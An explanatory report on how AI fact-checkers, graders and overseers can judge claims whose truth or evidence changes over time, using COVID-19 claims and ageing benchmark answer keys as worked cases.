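# Building AI judges of truth when the truth of claims changes over time

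## What does it mean for the truth of a claim to change?

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a claim or an answer. Such judges check facts for the public and help AI developers score and train other models. The correct verdict on many of the claims they judge depends on the date, because officeholders change, new studies overturn old ones and agencies redefine their terms.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it can use this skill to answer questions. Its developers stop collecting text at a date called the *training cutoff*, so its training data includes little or nothing from after that date. Its *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone, which are the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge doesn't change until somebody trains the model further or edits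 the weights. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which software searches the web or a document store and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a system without recent information that was asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death and reported that he was alive. Developers try to prevent such answers by telling chatbots when to search. The instructions collected in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) require a web search for anything after the model's knowledge cutoff. Even when asked for a picture of the current president, the chatbot must first look up who that is.

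Models check facts much better when they are given relevant documents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on claims taken from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Using only what they learned in training, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.31. When given the passage that settled each claim, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77.

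AI judges do three jobs. A fact-checker rules on claims for readers. A grader scores other models' answers, usually against *gold labels*, the verdicts or answers in a test's answer key. An overseer gives verdicts that developers use to train, correct or approve another AI system. An outdated verdict from a fact-checker misinforms readers, one from a grader marks a right answer wrong, and one from an overseer can pass the error on to the system being trained.

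### Four kinds of change

When people say that the truth about something has changed, they may mean that the world changed. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania until January 2023, and Josh Shapiro has held the office since. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 who governs the state in 2024. The model had a cutoff of September 2022, and it named Wolf, which would have been correct at that time.

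Sometimes only the evidence for a claim changes. The virus that causes COVID-19 travelled through the air in early 2020 much as it did two years later, but researchers needed time to establish how far it could travel and how much this mattered. Their later findings apply to 2020 as well. Shapiro's inauguration, by contrast, changed who was governor only from that day on, so it is still false that he was governor in 2022.

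The words of a claim can also change meaning. In November 2017, American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. For a patient who measured 135/85 both before and after the announcement, "this patient has high blood pressure" went from false to true because the same words now expressed a different claim.

The old verdict may also have been a mistake, contradicted by evidence that already existed when it was published. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), editors at the American fact-checking site label the repair of a factual error "CORRECTION" and a clarification or update "UPDATE". This distinction matters when assessing a judge, because many corrections mean that it is a poor judge, while many updates may only mean that its subject changes quickly.

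Real cases can combine changes in the world with changes in how we measure it. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists "What is the largest economy in Africa?" among test questions whose answers have expired. The answer in the 2020 key is Nigeria, but in 2025 the correct answer was South Africa. The ranking changes as economies grow and shrink, but it also depends on exchange rates and methods of calculation. Nigeria took first place in 2014 when its statisticians revised how they computed national output.

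### The two dates of a verdict

A verdict on a changeable claim needs two dates. The *reference time*, t, is the date for which the claim is to be judged. The *evidence date*, s, is the latest date from which the judge may use evidence. The correct label, y(c, t, s), is the verdict on claim c at time t that the evidence available by s justifies. Niwa and colleagues use three labels: Supported if the evidence backs the claim at the reference time, Refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and Not Enough Information otherwise.

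The table varies t and s separately for two claims. For the claim about the governor, "earlier" means June 2022 and "later" means June 2024. For the claim about the virus, "earlier" means March 2020 and "later" means March 2022.

| Reference time t | Evidence date s | "Josh Shapiro is governor of Pennsylvania" | "The COVID-19 virus can spread through the air across a room" |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | earlier | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
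| earlier | later | Refuted | Supported |
| later | earlier | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
| later | later | Supported | Supported |

If the evidence date s is fixed at "later", the verdict on the governor still depends on t, because the world changed. The verdict on the virus depends only on s. A redefinition changes neither date, because it replaces c with another claim. A mistake does not change y, because the judge's recorded verdict was different from y all along.

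Llama 2's answer belongs in the third row. Its knowledge ended in 2022, before that November's election, and the question was about 2024. The model in effect gave the answer for t = 2022. It could have ruled out Wolf even without newer text, because Pennsylvania bars its governors from a third consecutive term and he was serving his second.

PolitiFact fixes both dates by rule. According to Adair, it bases its rulings on when the speaker made the statement and on the information available at that time, so the ruling on a statement made on day d is y(c, d, d). This is fair to the speaker, who could not have known about later studies. A reader who finds the ruling two years later probably wants y with current evidence instead, and the two values can differ without either being an error. Fact-checkers faced this conflict over the claim that the pandemic began in a laboratory.

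Researchers who need only one kind of change can leave out one of the dates. Elbadry and colleagues write a\*(φ, t) for the recorded answer at time t, where φ is a pair such as "Pennsylvania" and "head of government". They count a fact as drifted for a given model if the answer at the model's cutoff differs from the answer at the date of their snapshot of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Both answers come from the same snapshot, so s is fixed. This method detects changes of governor or football coach, but it would miss a scientific finding that had overturned an earlier one, because the snapshot would give the new finding as the answer for the earlier date too.

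Database designers faced the problem of two dates long before AI judges existed. A payroll table that overwrites last year's salary can no longer show what the firm paid then, or what its clerks thought it paid. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) proposed three kinds of time to clear up confused terminology, and *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) standardized the definitions of the two that matter here. The *valid time* of a fact is when it is true in the world the database models. Its *transaction time* is when it is current in the database. Users usually supply valid times, which may be in the future. The system assigns transaction times itself, and these cannot be in the future. Nobody can change past transaction times. A table that records both kinds of time is called *bitemporal*.

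Some recent retrieval systems for language models use this idea. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes one that puts an end date on a superseded fact instead of deleting it. Its operators can then look up what was true in 2019, or what the system would have told a user in March, before it received a later restatement. They need the second kind of lookup when they have to account for a decision the system made on the evidence it had at the time.

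*TOKI* (2026), a memory design for AI agents, has a look-up that takes one argument for each kind of time. In its running example, the memory holds that a patient, Alice, has taken penicillin since March, and on April 15 a new entry gives the drug as amoxicillin. A look-up with the system date set to April 1 returns penicillin. The two entries conflict over a shared period, and a judge needs evidence beyond the two dates to tell whether the world changed because Alice's doctor changed the prescription, or somebody had recorded the wrong drug.

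The reference time t is the same as valid time. The evidence date s is similar to transaction time, but transaction time records when a particular database stored a fact. If a study appears in January and enters the database in March, it is available evidence in February even though the database does not yet contain it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper on testing models' forecasts against events that have already happened, uses the earliest date on which the public could have verified a claim, which is closer to s than transaction time is. It has a model find this date and instructs the model to treat that task separately from deciding whether the claim is true.

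### Truth, evidence and authority

The label y(c, t, s) describes what the evidence supports, which may differ from both the truth and what authorities accept. Whether the virus crossed rooms in March 2020 does not depend on s. The claim of airborne spread was true then, but the evidence had not settled it, and the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. The organization revised its guidance in 2021. A judge that relied on the organization's original statement would have returned Refuted when the evidence warranted only "not enough evidence".

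Deferring to authorities is still reasonable most of the time, because they have usually seen more of the evidence than a model with ten search results and are better placed to weigh it. For some claims, the authority's decision makes the claim true. The heart associations set their own threshold, so they could not have been wrong about where it was. Deference goes wrong when an authority is more confident than its evidence justifies, or is slow to revise its position when the evidence changes. A judge can notice this only if it looks at the evidence as well as the announcement.

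Gold labels often combine support with acceptance. Niwa and colleagues let annotators use only pages from 1,397 web domains that an outside institution had vetted, such as the sites of governments, newspapers and listed companies. This makes the labels reproducible and excludes anonymous material. It also makes Supported mean "supported by accountable sources", so a true claim documented only on an unvetted site would be labeled as not having enough information.

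That label covered 559 of their 1,913 claims, or 29%. All but two claims had at least one candidate page from a permitted site, so the label nearly always means that people read the available pages and could not settle the claim. In other collections, evidence can be missing mainly because of how the search was done. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found no evidence dated on or before the claim's date for 54% of the claims in one collection, but it discarded pages without a usable date, so more evidence may have existed.

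Whether "Not enough evidence" is the correct verdict therefore depends on the date. For airborne spread, it was correct in March 2020 and wrong in March 2022. A judge that repeats it in 2022 is wrong, and so is a test that marks the 2020 verdict wrong using an answer key written two years later. The value of y does not always become more certain as s advances, because a retraction can move a claim from Supported back to undecided. Evidence also becomes outdated as t advances. For example, proof of who governed in June 2022 does not establish who governs in June 2024.

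### How often answers change

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) has the most detailed scheme for rating how fast answers change. It sorts questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, after many years, and never. The president of the United States typically changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold never changes. A second label records whether the answer changes at a steady rate. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is *non-stationary* because its answer can change by the hour during the Games but doesn't change between them.

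Their dataset holds 4,031 questions, of which 1,121 (28%) are non-stationary. The researchers drew largely on earlier collections of time-sensitive questions and had a model generate more, so these numbers do not measure how common changing answers are in general. Llama 3.3 classified each question thirteen times, and the most frequent class became the label. Three other models voted on whether the pace of change was steady, but a question counted as non-stationary whenever Llama's thirteen answers varied, regardless of the vote. Some of the 1,121 may therefore be questions Llama was merely unsure about. Six graduate students checked 240 questions, and their majority labels matched the dataset's class in 76% of cases and its label for steadiness in 78%.

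The classes indicate how far the evidence date can lag behind the reference time before a judge's answer becomes risky. A model with a year-old cutoff can usually name a country's capital but can't give a current share price. The classes are less useful for disputed science. A claim about how a virus spreads would fall near "never", since nature is not expected to change, but the verdict that the evidence supports may change within months.

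Estimates of how many questions have changeable answers depend on where the questions come from. Pletenev and colleagues found that, on average, 10% of the questions in six older sets widely used to test models had answers that can change. The share was 18% in Natural Questions, a set built from Google searches, and 6% in the trivia set TriviaQA. It was 46% among the 85 questions behind the Japanese fact-checking claims. When Pletenev and colleagues collected factual questions from users of an AI chat assistant, most were changeable, so they had to add 1,449 artificial questions with stable answers to balance the set. Changeable questions are therefore probably much rarer in the older tests than among the questions people ask chatbots, and a model's score on those tests is a poor guide to how it handles answers that change.

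## How should pandemic claims have been judged while the evidence was changing?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies, governments and social media companies ruled on many claims before scientists had settled them. The table lists four such claims, with the verdict the evidence justified at the time of the ruling and the verdict it justifies now. The underlying facts hardly changed between the two dates, so the verdicts differ mainly because of the evidence date.

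| Claim | Official ruling | Verdict on the evidence then | Verdict on the evidence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured | Facebook removes it as false, February 2021 | Not enough evidence, though most experts doubted it | Not enough evidence, though most still doubt it |
| The virus spreads through the air | The World Health Organization (WHO) denies it, March 2020 | Not enough evidence | Supported |
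| Masks help protect the public from infection | The US surgeon general denies it, February 2020 | Not enough evidence | Weakly supported |
| Hydroxychloroquine helps hospital patients with COVID-19 | The US drug regulator permits emergency use, March 2020 | Not enough evidence | Refuted |

"Not enough evidence" was the right label for all four claims at the earlier date. But people deciding whether to wear a mask or take a drug needed different advice in each case, which they couldn't get from the label alone.

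### The laboratory origin

On February 8, 2021, Facebook began removing posts that called COVID-19 "man-made or manufactured", after consulting the WHO and other health organizations, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that the company kept updating. It stopped on May 26, 2021, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, which uses this case to introduce its measurement of hindsight leakage, puts the removals in April 2020. That is the date of Rosen's original post, which did not mention the claim. A test built on the April date would limit a judge to evidence ten months older than Facebook had when it made the rule.

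The wording of the rule also matters, because a virus can leak from a laboratory without anybody having made it, for example if a researcher catches it from a bat sample. US intelligence agencies treat these as separate questions. They agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and most ruled out genetic engineering, as Fortune (2023) reported. But they disagreed about a laboratory accident. In June 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought an infected animal was the most likely source, while the FBI and the Energy Department's intelligence office favored a laboratory incident, according to The Washington Times (2023).

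In January 2025, the CIA shifted to the view, with "low confidence", that COVID most likely came from a laboratory. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* attributes the change to fresh analysis of existing material rather than new intelligence. So a verdict can change while the reference time and the evidence stay the same. The label y(c, t, s) assumes that a given body of evidence justifies one verdict, but trained analysts with access to much of the same material have reached opposite verdicts on this claim.

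Unlike the CIA, the WHO's advisory group of 27 experts judged in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). The WHO's director-general added that all hypotheses had to stay open, because China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about work at the city's laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that the group also had not seen other governments' intelligence reports, which the WHO had requested. Two judges with the same evidence date can therefore have different evidence.

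A laboratory accident was an open possibility in February 2021 and remains one. Facebook's rule covered the narrower claim that the virus was man-made. That claim had less support, but "debunked", the company's word for the claims on its list, was still too strong. Little direct evidence arrived between February and May, but scientists and officials took the question more seriously. Eighteen scientists wrote to the journal *Science* in mid-May asking for a proper investigation of both hypotheses, and President Biden ordered an intelligence review on the day Facebook dropped the rule. The company followed official and expert opinion both when it made the rule and when it withdrew it.

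### Airborne spread

On March 28, 2020, the WHO told its social media followers, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The WHO was more careful in a scientific brief that week, which said the virus might spread through the air during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's windpipe. The brief also noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne spread. That was weak evidence against airborne spread, since such reports rarely record a route of infection that nobody was looking for.

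Some evidence already suggested that the virus could spread through the air. In mid-March, van Doremalen and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus stayed infectious in a laboratory aerosol for the full three hours of their experiment. Of the 61 people who attended a choir practice in Washington State on March 10, 53 fell ill. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the outbreak the day after the WHO's post.

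In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal to health agencies to take airborne spread seriously. Within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out spread by aerosols in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. By the end of April 2021, the WHO was telling the public that people could be infected by inhaling aerosols, and that December it used the word "airborne".

Some of this delay was about the word "airborne". Infection control specialists had long reserved it for diseases such as measles, which fine particles can carry over long distances. In 2024 the WHO and other health agencies agreed on new terms that drop the old division between droplets and aerosols. The March 2020 statement was easier to defend under the specialists' narrow definition, but the public had not been told about it and would have taken the post to mean that the air in a room was safe. The statement was unreasonable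 when the WHO made it, because the evidence did not support a flat denial.

### Masks for the public

Jerome Adams, then the US surgeon general, wrote on February 29, 2020, that people should stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the virus, and because health workers needed them. The second reason was about who should get scarce masks, and it lapsed as factories made more. The first was a claim about how infection works, and it conflicted with the second, since a mask that protects a nurse probably gives a shopper some protection too.

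US health authorities began recommending cloth face coverings on April 3, 2020, after learning how often people without symptoms spread the virus. Three days later, the WHO still said there was no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community. It changed its advice on June 5. "No evidence that masks work" was close to accurate in April because researchers had run few good trials outside hospitals, but many people took it to mean that trials had shown masks to be useless.

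Later trials found a small effect or an uncertain one. In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues found infections in 1.8% of people advised to wear masks and 2.1% of those not advised to, a difference that chance could easily explain. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Promotion and free masks raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test fell by about 9%. A 2023 Cochrane review of trials concluded that masks in the community probably made little or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then objected to the headline that masks don't work and called the results inconclusive.

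Surgeon General Adams's statement about masks went too far when he made it, although his advice to leave masks for nurses was sensible that month. An AI judge that compares the statement with today's evidence should be careful not to overcorrect, because the trials also don't support the claim that masks greatly reduce infections across a community.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an emergency authorization for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on March 28, 2020, and revoked it on June 15. The claim "The FDA authorizes hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19" was true for those eleven weeks and false afterwards, because its truth depends on the agency's decision. The truth of "Hydroxychloroquine helps patients with COVID-19" did not change with the authorization, because the drug worked no better in April than in July.

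Emergency authorization requires only that a drug *may* be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency limited the drug's use to hospital patients who could not join a trial. The best-known early support came from a small French study. Twitter users pointed out at the time that the researchers had not assigned patients at random and had left out treated patients who went to intensive care or died. The journal retracted the study in 2024.

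The British RECOVERY trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Its investigators gave the drug to 1,561 patients and compared them with 3,155 who received usual care. After 28 days, 27% of the patients given the drug had died, compared with 25% of those who received usual care. The investigators announced the result on June 5, 2020, about ten weeks after they began enrolling patients.

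Unlike the WHO's statement on airborne spread, the FDA's authorization was undermined by new evidence, though doctors still argue about whether the agency should have issued it. A fact-checker who cited the authorization in April as proof that the drug worked would have been wrong even then, because permission to try a drug is not a finding that it helps.

### What Twitter made of the science

A judge that gathers its own evidence depends on which studies it finds. *Here's Your Evidence* (Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues, 2024) compared the conclusions of COVID-19 preprints, papers posted before peer review, with the attention they got on Twitter. The researchers collected about 25,300 preprints and 1.24 million tweets by 346,000 users. They labeled 200 users by hand as following or opposing official guidance, then trained a classifier to sort the rest by who retweeted whom. It classified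 29% as opponents. Two of the researchers then read the abstracts of 200 randomly chosen preprints on each of four topics and recorded whether each preprint agreed with the guidance.

| Topic | Random preprints against guidance | 20 most-tweeted preprints against guidance | Tweets from users who opposed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| Masks, distancing and other measures | 6.5% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
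| Dangers of the disease | 5.8% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |

They call the gap *false consensus*. Someone reading Twitter would have thought scientists were far more divided than they were. On vaccines, opponents' share of tweets was more than ten times the share of preprints on their side. That ratio is flawed because tweets were classified by the sender's position, not by what the linked paper concluded. Opponents often shared papers that recommended vaccination, picking out a finding that protection had faded. Comparing the most-tweeted preprints with a random sample is cleaner. Half of the most-tweeted vaccine preprints went against guidance, compared with about one in 24 in the random sample. The few most-tweeted preprints also drew between 33% and 73% of all Twitter mentions of their topics.

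Efstratiou and colleagues labeled every paper by the guidance in force when they did the labeling, though they acknowledge that official guidance changed during the period they studied, especially on drugs. A preprint from April 2020 with promising results for hydroxychloroquine therefore counts as going against guidance, even though the FDA's authorization of the drug was in force when the preprint appeared. They note that this labeling may inflate the share of dissenting papers, which would make the true gap between the science and Twitter wider than they report.

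The same choice can also hide dissent. A paper in favor of masks for the public counts as agreeing with guidance even if it came out in April 2020, when the WHO did not recommend them. The percentages therefore measure how much of the literature agreed with the authorities' later positions, not how often early dissenters turned out to be right. The researchers also count each paper once regardless of quality, though one large trial can outweigh dozens of small studies.

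### Deferring to official bodies

The simplest policy is to judge claims as the responsible authority does. YouTube adopted this policy in May 2020, when it banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. Facebook consulted the WHO before extending its list of false claims.

The false-consensus study also supports this policy, because a judge that finds papers through their popularity would get a badly skewed sample. Deference is workable at scale too. Rosen reports that Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of content in April 2020, based on around 7,500 articles by fact-checkers. That is more than 6,000 labels per article, and no company can re-examine the virology behind each label.

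When the authority is wrong, every judge that defers to it is wrong too, and the people who could have pointed out the error may lose their audience. In spring 2020, for example, a video arguing that the virus spread through the air contradicted the WHO. Facebook's 2021 rules allowed it to remove groups and accounts that kept sharing claims on the list.

Defenders of deferring to authorities can answer that authorities revise their positions, and that a platform can review its list when they do. In July 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, asked its Oversight Board whether to relax its COVID-19 rules. The board, which Fortune (2022) describes as 20 outside experts and civic leaders, recommended in April 2023 that Meta reassess each of the roughly 80 claims it was still removing. A judge can also defer more carefully than the platforms did, by recording the date of each official position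 and adopting its level of confidence. In March 2020, the WHO's scientific brief would have been a better guide than its social media post.

None of this helps when official bodies contradict each other. In June 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a release headed *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which treats a laboratory leak as established. (Anthony Fauci led the US institute for infectious diseases during the pandemic.) DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, went through the 67 documents published with it and found no intelligence assessment that supports the headline. A judge that defers to official bodies has to choose between this release and the WHO's panel, and it can't choose well without examining the evidence each relies on.

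### Weighing the evidence and stating a probability

Alternatively, the judge can weigh the studies itself and state how likely the claim is. Intelligence agencies do roughly this, giving a likelihood and, separately, their confidence in it. A reader who sees "more likely, with low confidence" learns that the evidence favors a claim but that there is little of it. Fauci's private notes from the pandemic contain a short argument for this approach. According to NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), Fauci was almost certain that the virus had a natural origin but kept an open mind about a laboratory leak, and he observed that two possible explanations need not be equally probable.

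A probability is also more useful than a label to people who have to act. Wearing a mask has few downsides, so a modest chance that it helps may be enough reason to wear one. Hydroxychloroquine can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a doctor should want a much higher chance of benefit before prescribing it. In April 2020 the claims that masks and hydroxychloroquine help both deserved the label "not enough evidence", but a reader who treated them alike would have been wrong about at least one.

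A language model can produce "70%" for any claim, and readers may trust the figure because it looks precise. Researchers can't score a judge's probability for a claim about how the pandemic began unless someone learns the answer, but they can test the judge's *calibration* on claims that do get settled. Calibration is the agreement between the judge's stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If about 70% of the drugs to which it gave a 70% chance of working did work, that is some reason to trust its other estimates. That reason is weaker for other kinds of claims, because evidence about a drug comes from trials, while evidence about a virus's origin comes partly from governments with something to hide.

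A judge that weighs arguments can also be misled by a bad but persuasive one, and researchers have used COVID-19 claims to test whether a debate between two models makes this less likely. If CIA analysts can go from undecided to leaning towards a laboratory origin without new evidence, a model's estimate may also depend a good deal on how somebody phrases the question. A judge can at least show this sensitivity by giving a range and naming the evidence that most changed its estimate.

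### Withholding a verdict

In May 2021, PolitiFact withdrew its rating of a September 2020 claim that the virus was man-made. It had rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its worst rating. Its editors removed the article from their database pending a fuller review, explaining that scientists now disputed an assertion by some of the article's sources, and called the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute. The withdrawal fits poorly with PolitiFact's rule of judging a statement by the information available at the time. But if the sources were overconfident in 2020, the rating was a mistake even on that year's evidence, and the change was partly a correction.

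The Associated Press (2021) report on Facebook's reversal quoted a defense of waiting to give a verdict, which was that the best current answer to some questions is "we don't know yet". A judge that waits has no verdict to retract, and it doesn't lead readers to expect that official verdicts will be reversed. Waiting also keeps a disputed claim available for other people to examine.

Against this stands the harm done by waiting. People went on sharing unventilated rooms throughout 2020, whether or not anybody had ruled on airborne spread. A small calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a judge gains 1 point for a correct verdict, loses k points for a wrong one and loses w points for leaving the question open. If its best verdict has probability p of being correct, ruling earns p − k(1 − p) on average and waiting earns −w. It should rule when

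p > (k − w) / (1 + k).

Suppose an AI judge gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 4 for a wrong one. If there is no penalty for waiting, the judge needs to be 80% sure before giving a verdict. If waiting loses it 1 point, 60% is enough. The penalty for waiting is small for claims about the origin of the virus, because a reader's daily decisions hardly depend on the answer, but it was large for claims about airborne spread in spring 2020.

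Supporters of withholding judgment can reply that a judge may leave a claim open and still recommend a precaution. In March 2020, "We don't know whether the virus spreads through the air, so open the windows" would have been accurate, and more useful than the WHO's denial that it did. They can add that the wait for an answer is sometimes short when somebody runs the right trial, as it was for hydroxychloroquine. But the pandemic's origin may never be settled, because intelligence officials told CBS News that China's lack of cooperation might prevent an answer. A judge that kept saying "not enough evidence" would then hide whatever the evidence does suggest.

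Weighing the evidence does best on these four cases, provided that the judge is well calibrated and finds a fair sample of the studies. The judge can still give official bodies heavy weight, because their view is evidence about what the studies contain. It can also withhold a verdict when p falls below the threshold and still report p. A judge that meets neither condition is safer deferring to the official position and reporting that position's date and confidence.

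### Published rules for AI models

The main published rules for AI models lean towards weighing the evidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, call for giving each viewpoint weight according to its factual support. The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This is the same trade-off as in the formula, without numbers. The Spec favors expressing doubt in ordinary words and giving figures only when a user asks for them or would clearly benefit.

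Anthropic's constitution, its January 2026 statement of how its Claude models should think and act, departs further from deference. Under it, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. A model following this rule, if asked about the WHO's denial of airborne spread, should have said that the evidence was unsettled. Claude should also state plain facts plainly and, by default, keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. The pandemic's origin is a factual question that has become politically heated, so a model has to work out how much of each instruction applies.

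A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking". The models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". That December, budget officials told agencies how to write the requirement into contracts. The order does not name a body to decide which information is reliable. A model that called the pandemic's origin uncertain would seem to satisfy the order's wording, but would contradict the intelligence director's 2026 release.

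## What happens to a test when its answer key goes out of date?

The answers in a test can expire, just as some official verdicts on COVID-19 did after only a few months. Researchers usually write an answer key once and use it for years. If an answer changes in the meantime, a model loses a point for giving the current answer and gains one for giving the old one. For example, the answer key of SelfAware, a test from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, but the answer is now India.

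In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in five popular tests. They had a language model pick out the *time-sensitive* questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025 their software looked up the current answer to each one, using Wikipedia or a Google search. They then compared these answers with each test's key and with the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024.

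### Three measures of ageing

For each time-sensitive question i, let yᵢ be the answer in the key, yᵢ\* the current answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer. Jiang and colleagues define three measures, all of them shares of the time-sensitive questions:

- The *Dataset Drift Score* is the share of questions where yᵢ ≠ yᵢ\*, so the key is out of date.
- The *Evaluation Misleading Rate* is the share where ŷᵢ = yᵢ\* but ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ, so the model gave the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
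- The *Temporal Alignment Gap* is the share where ŷᵢ = yᵢ\* minus the share where ŷᵢ = yᵢ. It is positive if the model agrees more with the world than with the key.

The drift score describes a test, while the misleading rate and the alignment gap describe a model's results on it. The misleading rate leaves out the credit that an old key gives for outdated answers, but the alignment gap includes it. Questions where the model matches both the old and the current answer cancel out, so the gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions where the key marks an outdated answer as correct.

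Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them are time-sensitive. If 30 of those 100 now have a different answer, the drift score is 30%. Two models each get 750 of the other 970 questions right. On the 30 changed questions, the older model gives the old answer 24 times and the current one 3 times. The newer model gives the old answer 6 times and the current one 21 times.

| | Older model | Newer model |
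|---|---|---|
| Score with the old key | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Score with current answers | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | 3% | 21% |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | −21 points | +15 points |

The newer model should win by 1.8 points, but with the old key it loses by 1.8 points. The correction to a model's overall score is its alignment gap times the share of time-sensitive questions, which for the newer model is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 points.

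A reversal like this happened on BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions. On its time-sensitive questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by 70.0% to 59.1% with the old key. With current answers, Qwen won by 63.8% to 57.6%. These questions make up about 14% of BoolQ, so the 17-point swing changes the gap between the models on the whole test by 2.4 points. An old key can therefore reverse the order of two models on the whole test only when their scores are close.

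### How much of a test expires

The drift scores are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole test. The last column of the table is the product of the two percentages before it.

| Test | Year | Time-sensitive share of the test | Drift score | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
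| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

A peer reviewer of the paper did this multiplication and complained that the effect was very small for three of the five tests. Jiang and colleagues replied that the whole-test figure understates the bias, because only time-sensitive questions can show it, and on those the misleading rate reached 24%. The reviewer's figure is more useful for comparing overall scores, but the drift score is more useful for checking whether a model's knowledge is current, since that depends mainly on the time-sensitive questions.

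Two of the published drift scores, those for BoolQ and Natural Questions, can't be right. Both are identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same tests, which suggests a copying error. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, matched the current answer on 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where it did not match the key. It matched both on the remaining 60.7%, so the key is still correct there and at most 39% of the answers can have changed, not the published 64%. The Natural Questions score is too low, because GPT-4o-mini matched only one of the two answers on 35% of the questions, and the two must differ on all of those. The same reasoning shows that at least 30% of BoolQ's time-sensitive answers have changed, so between 4% and 5% of the whole test is out of date.

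The other scores are uncertain too. Human reviewers judged about 90% of 105 sampled lookups to be accurate. A wrong lookup will usually count as drift, as will a key that was wrong from the start, so the drift score mixes these mistakes with real changes in the answer. The misleading rate also assumes that the grader follows the key, which AI graders don't always do.

### Tests of search systems

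Ageing doesn't always change a test's ranking. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied a test of retrieval alone in *Still Fresh?*. The test uses 203 questions that programmers asked on Stack Overflow about LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models. The documents come from LangChain's code repository and nine related ones. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the LangChain repository shrank by two thirds, from 11,037 document chunks to 3,628.

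The researchers kept the questions and the list of key facts a good answer needs. For each of the two dates, they had a language model judge which documents supported those facts. In the 2025 collection, 202 of the 203 questions still had support for every key fact, but much of that support had moved elsewhere. LangChain's own repository supplied 51% of the relevant documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025.

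They then ranked 14 retrieval models on both collections and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of the 91 pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so identical rankings score 1.

| What the score measures | Kendall's τ | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the first 50 results | 0.978 | 1 of 91 |
| Relevance and variety of the first 10 results | 0.846 | 7 of 91 |
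| Share of key facts covered by the first 20 results | 0.692 | 14 of 91 |

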